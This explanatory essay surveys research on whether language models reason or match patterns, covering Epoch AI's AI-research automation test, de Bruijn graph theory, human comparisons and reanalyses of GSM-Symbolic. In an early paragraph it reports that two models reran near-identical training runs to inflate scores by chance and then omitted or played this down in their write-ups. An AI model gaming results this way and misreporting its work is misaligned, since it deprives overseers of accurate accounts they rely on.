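Epoch AI, a research group, directly tested whether AI models could invent a way of training a language model further that would beat a strong existing method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips that run most AI training, and no internet access. For comparison, Epoch used a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The technique came from a recent human paper that neither model had seen.

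Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous count, but only 15% after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would produce a better score. Their working showed that they recognised this would inflate the results, yet Sol left it out of its write-up and Fable 5 mentioned it only in passing.

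If these models could reason their way to new methods in general, one would expect them to have done better. But the test also measured how well they could carry out an idea, which was difficult even for models that did not have to think of it. Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper still failed to match its score, and so did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text. Feedback in this kind of research is also much slower and less reliable than in mathematics, where a mathematician can check a step of a proof as soon as it is written. A training run takes hours and returns a score that depends partly on chance.

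Epoch also compared the models with a single published success. It did not ask human researchers to invent a technique with the same budget, and many of them would presumably have failed too. It did not test the unreleased model that produced OpenAI's October proofs either. The result is good evidence that two strong public models could not do this piece of research in late 2026, but weak evidence that language models can only recombine what they have read.

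### Do people do anything else?

People who think language models reason reply that human discovery is largely recombination too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer repeats the common saying that mathematicians "only have a few tricks in their bag" and reuse them. Sauer's own trick is to replace a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used that trick in its solutions to two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart".

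Those solutions clearly used a human idea. Sauer still calls them "deeply creative", because recognising that an old trick applies in an unexpected place is much of what mathematicians do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) goes further in *The Mathocalypse*, crediting all 372 papers with "clever new ideas" that people could put to further use once they understood them.

The reply answers the claim that recombination can't be reasoning. Reasoning requires that each step follow and that the procedure work on unfamiliar cases, but it doesn't require new components. Someone who proves a theorem from known lemmas has reasoned.

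This argument is less effective against a critic who asks where the ideas came from. People invented Strassen's theory, Elkies's search technique and Sauer's trick, and the models then used them. Those inventions had precursors too, so the useful question is how far a model can go beyond the closest work in its training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure that distance for its proofs, because the training data are secret.

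## The view that fitting and reasoning are ends of one scale

A third view holds that fitting and reasoning differ only in degree, whereas the first two treat them as rivals. Nadgir and colleagues express this view mathematically by measuring how much of the preceding text a model needs to choose the next token. If a few recent tokens are enough, the model can work step by step, but if the choice depends on a long stretch of text, it has to recognise a pattern in the whole stretch.

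Long addition shows why the amount of text matters. To fill in one column, a solver needs two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 200 cases (10 × 10 × 2), however long the sum is. A model that writes the two digits and the carry next to each other can choose its next token based on the last few. It can learn the 200 cases as it would learn any other pattern, then combine them to solve sums it has never seen. If a model writes only the answer, it has to use all the digits at once, and long sums have far too many combinations of digits to learn one by one. On this view, a model fits each small step and reasons by putting the steps together.

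### Few edges, many paths

Nadgir and colleagues represent the steps with a de Bruijn graph, a map of which short sequences can follow which. Suppose there are two tokens, 0 and 1, and the next token depends on the last four. Each of the $2^4 = 16$ sequences of four tokens is a node in the graph. Edges connect each node to the sequences made by dropping its oldest token and adding one at the end, so 0110 leads to either 1100 or 1101. Two edges leave every node, which makes 32 edges in all. With $V$ tokens and a context of length $c$, there are $V^c$ nodes and $V^{c+1}$ edges.

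The number of sequences grows rapidly with their length, from about a million at 20 tokens to about $10^{30}$ at 100 tokens, yet each one is a walk along the same 32 edges.

A chain of thought has to end in an answer, so the theory keeps only edges that lead forward, without loops, from a set of starting nodes to a set of answer nodes. A path counts as covered if every edge on it occurs in at least one training example. Suppose the examples are a uniform random sample of all the paths, $|E|$ is the number of edges, and $P_\epsilon$ is the expected number of examples needed to cover all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of the paths. Then

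$$P_\epsilon \le \frac{|E|}{\epsilon}.$$

With at most 32 edges and $\epsilon = 0.05$, 640 examples are enough on average.

The bound holds because an edge that is easy to miss lies on few paths. If an edge lies on a fraction $p$ of the paths, the expected wait before it appears is $1/p$ examples, and until then its absence leaves at most a fraction $p$ of the paths uncovered. The product of the expected wait and the loss is therefore at most 1 for every edge, so the bound on the total loss depends only on the number of edges.

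Once the loops are removed, the two-token graph is too small to show much difference between the number of edges and the number of paths. With 20 tokens, a context of three, and up to three starting and three answer nodes, the theorems allow a graph with at most 84,000 edges and more than six trillion paths. About 1.7 million random examples would cover 95% of the edges. The longest path in this graph has at least 51 steps, but paths of seven steps or fewer contain every edge. In general, for a context of $c$ tokens, paths of at most $2c+1$ steps are enough, because $c$ new tokens replace the whole context. Short worked examples could therefore teach a model every step it needs for much longer problems.

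An edge can appear in the training data without the model learning it, so the team also trained small transformers on random paths. The number of examples they needed grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of edges. Some models could reproduce more than 95% of the paths after training on as few as one in 100 billion. But this efficiency depended on how the examples were written. When the team relabelled the tokens with a code that changed every few positions, the underlying structure was the same but no longer visible, and the models needed many more examples. They seem to have learned the transitions as written and missed the simpler underlying rule.

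Reasoning requires more than relying on few tokens, since a model that recites a memorised poem also needs only the last few words. One difference is that a model that has learned the edges of a task can follow paths it has never seen, whereas the poem is a single path. Following new paths is not enough either, because a program that picks each word from the previous two will produce new sentences without working anything out. The recent tokens also have to contain everything that matters for the rest of the problem. Nadgir and colleagues call a summary like this a state, and tested what happens when a model writes one down more or less often.

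### Equations with and without a running record

In one experiment, researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on 50,000 equations that took up to 12 operations to solve, such as $-4(2x+13)+10=-122$. Some copies learned to write the new equation after every operation, so "subtract 10 from both sides" was followed by $-4(2x+13)=-132$. Others wrote it after every two to seven operations, or listed the operations without ever writing it. Another copy learned to answer without writing any steps.

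On 1,000 new equations, the model that restated the equation after every operation got 97.3% right. The one that never restated it got 58.7%, hardly better than the 56.4% of the model that wrote no steps at all. The amount of training text does not explain the gap, because a model that restated every equation did nearly as well when trained on about half as many problems. Its accuracy held up on problems of up to 12 operations, the most in its training, and then dropped, so it did not show the generalisation to much longer problems that the theory allows.

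Next, with a fixed probability at each step of the working, the team replaced the operation the model was about to write with a random one, such as "add 5 to both sides". An operation on both sides leaves the solution unchanged, so a careful solver can undo it and carry on.

| How often the model restated the equation | Chance of a random operation at each step | Right answers out of 1,000 | Share of right answers reached despite an inserted operation |
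|---|---|---|---|
| After every operation | 20% | 333 | 26.4% |
| After every operation | 30% | 190 | 34.2% |
| Never | 20% | 473 | 65.3% |
| Never | 30% | 428 | 79.4% |

Interference hurt the model that worked step by step much more. At the 20% setting, its accuracy fell from 97.3% to 33.3%, and it solved only about 88 of the problems in which the team had interfered. The model that never restated the equation solved about 309. Interference hurt it less because its answers depended little on what it had written. Even without interference, 16.6% of its right answers came after incorrect steps, compared with none of the step-by-step model's.

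So a drop in accuracy alone does not show that a model is fitting. Someone who looked only at the drop would have mistaken the step-by-step model for the pattern matcher. This test altered the working but not the problem, so it differs from tests that change a problem's names or numbers. In both kinds of test, a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what the model was relying on.

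Some of the damage may come from harder algebra. An inserted division can leave an equation such as $64/5 = -12x/5 - 44/5$, and undoing the division takes another step, where the team might interfere again. A separate check shows more directly that the model used its record. When the team inserted an equation from a different problem, models that made frequent restatements tended to drop the earlier working and solve the new equation.

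The same training method helped with stories in which people move objects around and the model has to say what each person believes. Extra writing helped only when it gathered the information needed for the next step. Models that recorded the relevant facts and beliefs after every line got 86.6% of the questions right. Models that repeated each line and noted only what had just changed got 43.8%, although they wrote about three-quarters as much.

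### Reasoning with a short memory

These models had learned to keep records because their training examples contained records. To test whether ordinary reasoning models also work from recent text, Nadgir and colleagues limited how much two Qwen3 models (14 and 32 billion parameters) could see of their own chains of thought. Each model could always see the problem, but it could see only a fixed number of its own most recent tokens.

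| | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent tokens the smaller model needed to keep 75% of its normal accuracy | 70 | 400 | 900 |
| Recent tokens the larger model needed | 40 | 400 | 600 |
| Length of correct reasoning, in tokens | Over 992 | Over 4,027 | Over 6,054 |
| Share of normal accuracy the smaller model kept with as many random earlier tokens | 0% | 2% | 27% |

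The models could therefore do most of this work with only their recent text, which suggests that this text usually contained something like a state. The comparison with random tokens is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model given only scattered fragments of its text can hardly finish a sentence.

The test has other limits. It used only 192 problems from each of three public sets. A model that recognised a question could reach the answer with little memory of its working, since the question stayed visible throughout. The restriction also may not have fully excluded older text, because the model computed its internal record of each recent token while somewhat older tokens were still visible, and that record can carry information from further back. The result shows that these models can manage with little recent text, but not that they normally use so little.

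### People match patterns too

If fitting and reasoning are a matter of degree, one would expect people to do both. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave short everyday scenarios to 142 people and 46 models. In one, a drink or dish is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the food or drink gets warmer or colder. It should get colder, because it isn't on the stove. When it was coffee, 79% of people answered correctly, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew.

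People got 71% right across all the main scenarios, and the models tended to do worse on the same scenarios that people did. Across question types, people's results had a correlation of 0.89 with those of Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model. Inattention explains little of this, because a second group of people often repeated their wrong answers when they saw the same question again.

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked at the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They took a question about whether a painting is north or south of Ali and made small changes to it. Replacing the painting with a mountain should not affect the answer, while replacing "north" with "south" should. Some heads responded mostly to changes in content and others mostly to changes in the abstract relation. The activity of the content-sensitive heads predicted people's answers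 better. Switching those heads off also made the model's answers much less like people's, whereas switching off the relation-sensitive heads reduced the resemblance less than switching off heads at random.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. If sensitivity to irrelevant details proved that a model wasn't reasoning, it would prove the same about people. In earlier work by Lupyan, people who could state the rule for even numbers still sometimes called 798 odd, and many who got it right thought it "less even" than 400. Studdiford and Lupyan add that pattern matching suits daily life, where problems are open-ended and the details usually matter.

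The evidence from inside the models partly follows from the experiment's design. In a follow-up test, the scenarios differed only in content, so only attention heads that respond to content could have predicted which ones people found harder. Some of the human errors may also be sensible readings of an incomplete story. Someone who mentions a stew and a stove together usually means that the stew is cooking. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the scenarios are somewhat ambiguous, and that people can step back and see that they have made a mistake. Their argument is a good reason not to hold models and people to different standards, but it doesn't rule out that people reason differently when they slow down.

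The strongest models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 (90% correct) and GPT-5.2 (87%), did better than people but were less human-like. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that these models have learned more suitable patterns rather than more abstract representations of the problems, but they did not look inside the models. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2026) found that on formal logic problems, a larger share of the more capable models' errors matched known human fallacies. The two findings are compatible, since a model can make few errors even if most of them are human-like.

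Models and people can reach similar answers through different processes. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* argues that models often match people "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning". Studdiford and Lupyan could examine only the models' side of this comparison, because they had no way to switch off the corresponding parts of a person's brain.

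### Likely answers and learned symbols

Tom McCoy, a linguist at Yale University, has found signs of both fitting and more abstract processing in language models. Some of the clearest evidence of fitting comes from shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along in the alphabet. The decoding rule is the same whatever the message says, but McCoy's group reported in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) that OpenAI's o1 decoded 92% of messages correctly when the answer was a very probable string of text and 47% when it was a very improbable one. The model also tended to write more tokens when the answer was improbable.

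*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found a similar effect in other models, which handled ciphers better when the message was made of English words than when it was nonsense. GPT-4o was equally accurate on the first three letters only for English words with a shift of three, which suggests that it had memorised examples of that cipher. A model can follow a procedure and still rely on what usually comes next, which may even be a good way to guess when it is unsure of a letter.

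McCoy's more recent work concerns how networks represent structure. A network stores a sentence as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. If it simply added up the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", it couldn't tell "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks instead combine each word with its role, such as subject or object. Their formula is

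$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b,$$

where $f_i$ is the vector for a word and $r_i$ the vector for its role. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one by every number in the other, and $W$ and $b$ rescale and shift the result.

The team fitted this formula to a network's vectors, then replaced those vectors with the formula's output and ran the rest of the network. In small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters, average accuracy with the substitutes was at least 97% in every setting. The formula also closely approximated the vectors of seven large language models. The team could edit the roles to make a network that had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" behave as if the lawyer were the clever one. The formula worked for some combinations of word and role missing from the data used to fit it, such as "scientist" as a subject.

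Nobody had built these roles into the networks, so training on data can produce something like the symbols of traditional logic. This is not yet reasoning, because representing who helped whom is different from drawing a conclusion from it. McCoy and colleagues also stress that their formula describes the finished vectors, not how the network produces them, and they had to supply the list of possible roles themselves.

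McCoy compares the models' grasp of symbolic structure to a pointillist painting, according to Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026). Up close there are only dots, and from further away patterns appear. This differs from a scale, on which a model moves away from fitting as it moves towards reasoning, because a painting can show a picture while still consisting entirely of dots.

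### Whether the ends are distinct

Two things can lie on one scale and still differ in kind. Ice and water are both on the temperature scale, but they behave differently and for different reasons. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report something similar for questions about order.

Most people know at once that a windmill is larger than a toaster, even if they have never compared the two. Suppose they then learn that Leo is taller than Max, that Zoe is shorter than Owen, and that Owen is shorter than Max. They probably have to link these statements to work out that Leo is taller than Zoe. A larger difference in size should make the first kind of question easier, because the remembered sizes are easier to tell apart, but a larger gap in the height order should make the second kind harder, because there are more links to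 follow.

Russin and colleagues found these opposite effects in 40 people and in 15 of 18 language models. With unfamiliar names, 18 of 19 models also needed more written reasoning as the distance grew. In Qwen3-32B, erasing the model's stored ranking of American states by population harmed its direct answers about them, but not its ability to reason from an order given in the prompt. Disabling 32 attention heads that read the prompt had roughly the reverse effect. This is good evidence of two largely separate methods, at least for this task.

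It also exposes a gap in the measure that Nadgir and colleagues use. A question about a windmill and a toaster is very short, and the pair may never have occurred together in training. The model needs little text and handles a new combination, yet it answers from stored associations. Their theory describes chains of written steps better than answers straight from memory.

Defenders of a single scale can reply that the methods are hard to separate outside such tests. Russin and colleagues chose some questions that depended on memory and others that depended on the prompt. When they gave familiar items an unfamiliar order, the remembered order interfered. In 81 of 110 combinations of model and topic, direct answers were more accurate when the order in the prompt matched prior knowledge than when it was reversed. Letting the model write more steps improved its accuracy on the reversed orders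 in 98 of the 110. So the influence of memory varies by degree, even within one model and one problem. A model also learns from training data how to follow links between statements, just as it learns the sizes of windmills.

Russin and colleagues also trained small networks on data that ranged from a few very common orderings to many equally common ones. Networks at the first extreme learned to remember orderings, and those at the second learned to work them out from the prompt. Over a broad range in between, the same network did both well. These in-between networks had two methods available, and there is no sign that they used a single method halfway between the two.

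This suggests that the scale is real but measures a mixture of fitting and reasoning. The intermediate models in Nadgir and colleagues' work could also be mixtures. On the story questions, accuracy fell steadily as the models recorded the state less often. A single method may have gradually changed, or the models may have worked step by step on fewer questions and guessed from the overall pattern on the rest.

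## Do scores hold when names and numbers in a problem change?

People who think that models only fit patterns predict that accuracy will fall when the names or numbers in a problem change but its logic doesn't. The best-known test of this prediction is GSM-Symbolic, a set of altered school arithmetic questions that researchers at Apple published in October 2024. They tried it on 25 language models and suggested that scores fell because the models were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). Since then, two teams have re-examined the statistics, and a third has repeated the most striking part of the test with newer models. Little of the original claim holds for the strongest models, but more of it holds for the small open models of the time.

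### One question in five forms

Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of word problems that need only basic arithmetic. GSM8K is public, so a model may have seen its questions and answers in training. The researchers replaced the names and numbers with blanks, filled in the blanks in 50 different ways, and tested each model on all 50 versions of the 100-question set. They also made harder versions with one or two extra conditions, and a version with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

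The table shows one question in each form. The original and the version with new numbers paraphrase real items, and the rest are made-up examples in the same style.

| Form | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A woman has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. How many balls came in the tube? | 14 |
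| New name | The same question, but the woman is Valeria | 14 |
| New name and numbers | Valeria has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals and 30 rings, and the balls bring the total to 238 | 90 |
| Extra condition | Valeria has the same 238 toys, but gives a third of the balls to a neighbour. How many balls does she have left? | 60 |
| Irrelevant clause | Valeria has the same 238 toys, but five of the blocks are a bit smaller than average. How many balls came in the tube? | 90 |

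Before each question, the models saw eight worked examples from GSM8K, and they wrote out their steps. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One extra condition | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
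| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Most of the open models scored several points lower when the names and numbers changed, but GPT-4o's score barely moved. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Because most models did better on the original questions than on the altered ones, Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected contamination.

The irrelevant clause lowered scores far more. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The right answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The team attributed this to template matching, since a remark like this usually calls for subtraction in the problems that models train on.

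### How far chance can move a score

The 100 questions are a sample of all the similar questions that someone could have asked, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. Suppose that a model has a probability $p$ of getting any such question right, and that the $N$ questions on a test are independent random draws. The number of right answers then has a variance of $Np(1-p)$. For a model that gets 90% right on 100 questions, the variance is 9, so the standard deviation is 3 questions. As a share of the test, this is the standard error of the score:

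$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} = 0.03$$

A model whose true accuracy is 90% could easily score 87% on one set of 100 questions and 93% on another. The usual error bar, about two standard errors either way, runs from 84% to 96%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such error bars are too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. A drop of three or four points on a 100-question test means little by itself. Using 50 versions of each question doesn't remove this uncertainty, because all 5,000 items still come from the same 100 templates, and the score on the original questions comes from only 100 items.

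*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, by Desi Ivanova and two colleagues in ICLR Blogposts, applies this reasoning to Apple's published scores. When the 25 models were analyzed individually, only three did significantly worse with new names and numbers, and one did significantly better.

The same formula also accounts for the spread of scores across the 50 versions, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had stressed. For Gemma2-9b, the best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. At the model's average of 79.1%, independent draws would give a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the observed standard deviation was only 3. The best and worst of 50 random draws are typically about four and a half standard deviations apart, so a gap of 12 or 13 points is unremarkable. The spread also grew as the questions got harder, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign that pattern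 matching was becoming more difficult. The formula predicts this too, because $p(1-p)$ rises as accuracy falls towards 50%.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that Ivanova's assumptions are the wrong way to model a reasoner. They argue that someone who truly understands a question should solve it whatever the names are, so the answers should hardly vary. They grant that their results are not statistically significant under those assumptions. Their reply is somewhat convincing when only the names change, since that doesn't make the arithmetic harder. But it requires models never to slip, and a solver with a sound procedure can still occasionally carry it out wrongly.

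### Comparing each question with its own variants

Comparing two overall percentages wastes information, because the original and altered tests share their templates. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again and compared each question with its own variants. They used a mixed model, a statistical method that estimates one effect common to all questions while letting each question have its own difficulty. In statisticians' shorthand, the formula is

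$$\text{Correct} \sim \text{Variant} + (1 \mid \text{Id})$$

"Correct" records whether the language model got an item right. "Variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for an altered one. "Id" is the template, and the term in brackets gives each template its own starting level. Written out in full, the formula is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Variant}_{ij} + u_i$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of a right answer to version $j$ of template $i$, and $u_i$ is higher for templates that the model finds easier. The number of interest is $\beta_1$. If it is zero, altering a question makes no difference, and if it is negative, altered questions are harder. To see how much $\beta_1$ depended on the choice of questions, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, fitted the formula again, and did this 2,000 times for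 each model.

Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the altered questions, and none did significantly better. Testing 20 models makes a false alarm more likely. After a correction for this, only Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, still did significantly worse, with its accuracy falling from 60% to 39.7%.

The other drops are probably not all due to chance. In the new run, 19 of the 20 models did worse on the altered questions, and scores fell by 5.3 points on average. These results are not independent, since the models all answered the same questions and many belong to the same families. Still, a test built on 100 templates can easily miss a real five-point drop in a single model. In ICLR Blogposts, Ivanova's team pooled one model from each family and found weak evidence of a general decline. The result was just significant for the largest models (p = 0.047) and just short of significance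 for the smallest (p = 0.078).

The new run also casts doubt on some of Apple's figures. The largest drop in the original table is Gemma-7b's, from 50% to 25.6%. But the table gives the same 25.6%, with the same spread, for the version of Gemma-7b tuned to follow instructions, which started from only 33%. The two versions of Llama3-8B also share a score, which makes the untuned version appear to improve by nearly 14 points. These look like copying errors. When Długosz and colleagues reran the untuned models, Gemma-7b barely changed (48% to 47.7%) and Llama3-8B got worse (55% to 47.4%). Ivanova's team had found Gemma-7b to be one of three models that did significantly worse, and Llama3-8B was the one that had seemed to do better.

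### Larger numbers and other causes

Some of the decline occurs because the altered questions contain larger numbers. In the template for the toy question, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so it could never produce the original question, which has 62 toys and 14 balls. Długosz and colleagues found the same tendency across the whole set. The share of numbers below a given size differs between the original and altered questions by up to 12 percentage points.

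The team measured this effect by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, which roughly counts the digits. The original toy question totals 5.1 and Valeria's version 7.4. Higher totals went with more wrong answers in four of the eight models that had done significantly worse on the altered questions. When the team added this measure to the formula, the effect of altering the question was no longer significant in four models.

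However, an estimated decline can lose statistical significance without disappearing. Before the adjustment for number size, altering a question multiplied Phi-3.5-mini's odds of a right answer by 0.33. After it, the factor was 0.59, so number size may account for much of that model's decline. Gemma-2b's factor rose only from 0.42 to 0.49. Most of its estimated decline remained, but the estimate became slightly too uncertain to be statistically significant.

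Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered and rejected this explanation. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on the original questions and 98.3% on the altered ones. If each solution has three or four equations, that difference would lower the score by about two points. The model's score fell by 7.9 points in Apple's run and 3.4 in the new one, so arithmetic errors could explain about a quarter of the first drop and more than half of the second. They cannot explain the much larger drops on questions with extra conditions, but those questions also require more reasoning.

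One answer to Valeria's question shows how hard it can be to tell whether a wrong answer comes from bad arithmetic or bad reasoning. Mistral-7B-Instruct added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158, got −80, and concluded that the problem contained an error. The wrong sum is an arithmetic error, but subtracting in the wrong order and treating the negative result as a fault in the problem are reasoning errors.

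To look for other causes, Długosz and colleagues rewrote the worked examples in four ways and tested the eight models again. Two of the new formats used ordinary English, one of them with headings for the given quantities, the target and the solution. The other two asked for a short Python program, so that a computer did the arithmetic. The models reacted differently:

- Phi-2 still did worse on altered questions in both English formats, but not when it wrote code. This suggests trouble with arithmetic.
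- Gemma-2b stopped doing worse when it had to list the given quantities first. It may have been losing track of which number belonged to which object.
- Llama3-8B did badly on all questions in the new English formats. Its score on the originals fell from 55% to 21% in one and 16% in the other, and it often gave no answer, perhaps because it could not follow the format and solve the problem together.
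- Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B did significantly worse only with the original format, and number size did not explain it. The team could find no explanation except patterns learned in training.

Długosz and colleagues present these as hypotheses, and the evidence for some is weak. Gemma-2b got at most 21% of the original questions right in any format, so a decline would be hard to see. Gemma-2-9b's score fell by 7.9 points with the original format and 5.5 with the plainer English one. Only the first drop was significant, but the two drops are too close in size to show that the format mattered.

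Number size cannot fully explain why smaller models in general lose accuracy when problems change. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) describes a test of 34 models on high-school problems with new names and contexts but the same numbers and answers. Accuracy fell by 9–11% for the smaller models and also fell measurably for stronger ones. The changes went beyond swapping names, so they may have made some of the questions harder to read.

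### Whether the irrelevant clause was irrelevant

None of this explains the drops caused by the irrelevant clause. Długosz and colleagues did not study that part of the test, but Ivanova's team found that all 25 models did significantly worse on it. GPT-4o's drop of nearly 32 points is about ten times the standard error in the example above.

A wrong answer here is evidence of poor reasoning only if the clause is clearly irrelevant, and some of the clauses aren't. One question asks how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The official answer ignores the donation, but the question makes it a condition, and people don't usually state conditions that are irrelevant to their question. The eight worked examples also encourage a model to use the donation numbers, because every number in those examples goes into the calculation.

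Other mistakes are harder to excuse. In one problem, the task is to work out what Liam should pay for school supplies at today's prices. The problem also mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, which doesn't affect the answer. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off anyway and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

In 2026 another team repeated the test to see how much of the drop came from ambiguity. Apple had not released its irrelevant clauses, so the team had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones for 1,000 altered questions, of which 945 were usable. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions, and their scores fell by about as much as scores had in the original study. The team then kept only the 117 questions whose added clause GPT-5.5 judged truly irrelevant. On those, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

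The GPT-4o result is the most informative because the team used the version that was current when Apple's paper came out. Better training of newer models cannot explain why its drop shrank so much, so the choice of clauses must be the reason. One clause that passed the audit mentioned a 15% discount for buying 50 or more anchors, in a question about a smaller order. A model that turned every mention of a discount into a multiplication would get the question wrong, so ignoring the clause takes some understanding. In one rejected clause, officials reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and found them to be worth two points instead of three. That could well change the answer, so a model that used it would not be making a mistake.

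The audit has serious weaknesses, though. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the clauses, while Claude Opus 4.6, which also judged them, kept 36%. Their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This matters less because the team could not distinguish the drops from zero on either selection, but it still shows that "irrelevant" had no stable meaning in this test. The sample is also small, at 117 questions. With 95% accuracy, the standard error is about two points, so the team could miss a real drop of three or four points, but not one of 30.

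A bigger problem is that the filter may have kept the easy cases. A language model chose them, and if one strong model can identify an irrelevant clause when asked directly, another can probably ignore it when solving the problem. GPT-5.5 rejected a remark that some goods had been on sale for €12 each the month before. If the question is about today's price, a careful reader would ignore that remark, just as o1-preview should have ignored last year's prices. So the audit may have removed some fair questions that models get wrong, along with the unfair ones.

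One of Apple's own experiments is also harder to explain by ambiguity. Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the worked examples with eight whose problems contained irrelevant clauses and whose solutions ignored them. If the models had only misjudged what the questioner wanted, these examples should have corrected the mistake. Yet Llama3-8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Both models are small, so the result is only weak evidence about GPT-4o, but it suggests that they had real difficulty with irrelevant information.

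Testing people on the same questions would settle much of this. If careful readers also subtract the small kiwis, the question is at fault. People had trouble with the question about Ali's stew, so they may not do well on these questions.

### What remains of the claim

A weaker version of Apple's finding holds for the small open models of 2023 and 2024. Most of them probably did a few points worse when the names and numbers changed, partly because the numbers were larger, and Phi-2 did much worse. The models also handled irrelevant information badly, even with examples to guide them. We would expect these results if the models relied partly on recall and templates, but a model that drops from 80% to 75% still solves most of the altered questions. Recall of the original answers cannot explain this, because the answers had changed.

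GPT-4o's score did not change when the names and numbers did, and o1-preview's drop of about three points could be due to chance. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered both scores far more. The re-run suggests that much of GPT-4o's loss came from clauses that a reasonable reader might have used, though the exact amount is unknown without the original clauses. The two Claude models showed no sign of a large drop when the clause was clearly irrelevant.

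However, steady scores do not show that a model reasons, because one stored template would fit every variant of a question. To detect reliance on a template, a test must include questions for which the template gives the wrong answer, such as a well-known riddle altered so that its famous answer no longer fits.

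## Do models notice when a familiar-looking problem is different?

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), an early test of whether models rely on templates, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues altered familiar tasks so that the usual answers were wrong. One of these "counterfactual tasks" was addition in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 47 + 38 is 86 instead of 85. The language models of the time could do some of the altered tasks, but they did much worse on them than on the usual versions.

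A model can fail such a test because it lacks a procedure that would work, or because it has one but doesn't select it. A British tourist in Paris who looks the wrong way before crossing the road usually knows that the French drive on the right, but hasn't used that knowledge. If models lack procedures for unfamiliar problems, that supports the view that they only fit. If they have the procedures but don't always select them, they can reason, but unreliably.

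Some wrong answers also come from reasonable readings of an odd question, as with some of the irrelevant clauses in Apple's test. Altering a problem can make it harder as well as less familiar, and even a careful reasoner would be less accurate on a harder problem.

### Riddles without a trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. The results, which they call riddle riddles, look like riddles but need only a literal answer. Here is one pair, slightly shortened:

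| | Genuine riddle | Literal question in riddle form |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Two fathers and two sons go fishing and catch three fish. They have one each. How is this possible? | Two fathers and two sons go fishing and catch four fish. They have one each. How is this possible? |
| Answer | They are a grandfather, a father and a son | They are four people |

The famous answer is wrong for the second question, because three people with one fish each would leave a fish over.

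With extended reasoning off, the team asked nine models all 60 questions, ten times each, and requested one definite answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also gave each of 100 adults at Princeton University six of the questions, and excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle. To check for recall, they gave each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word.

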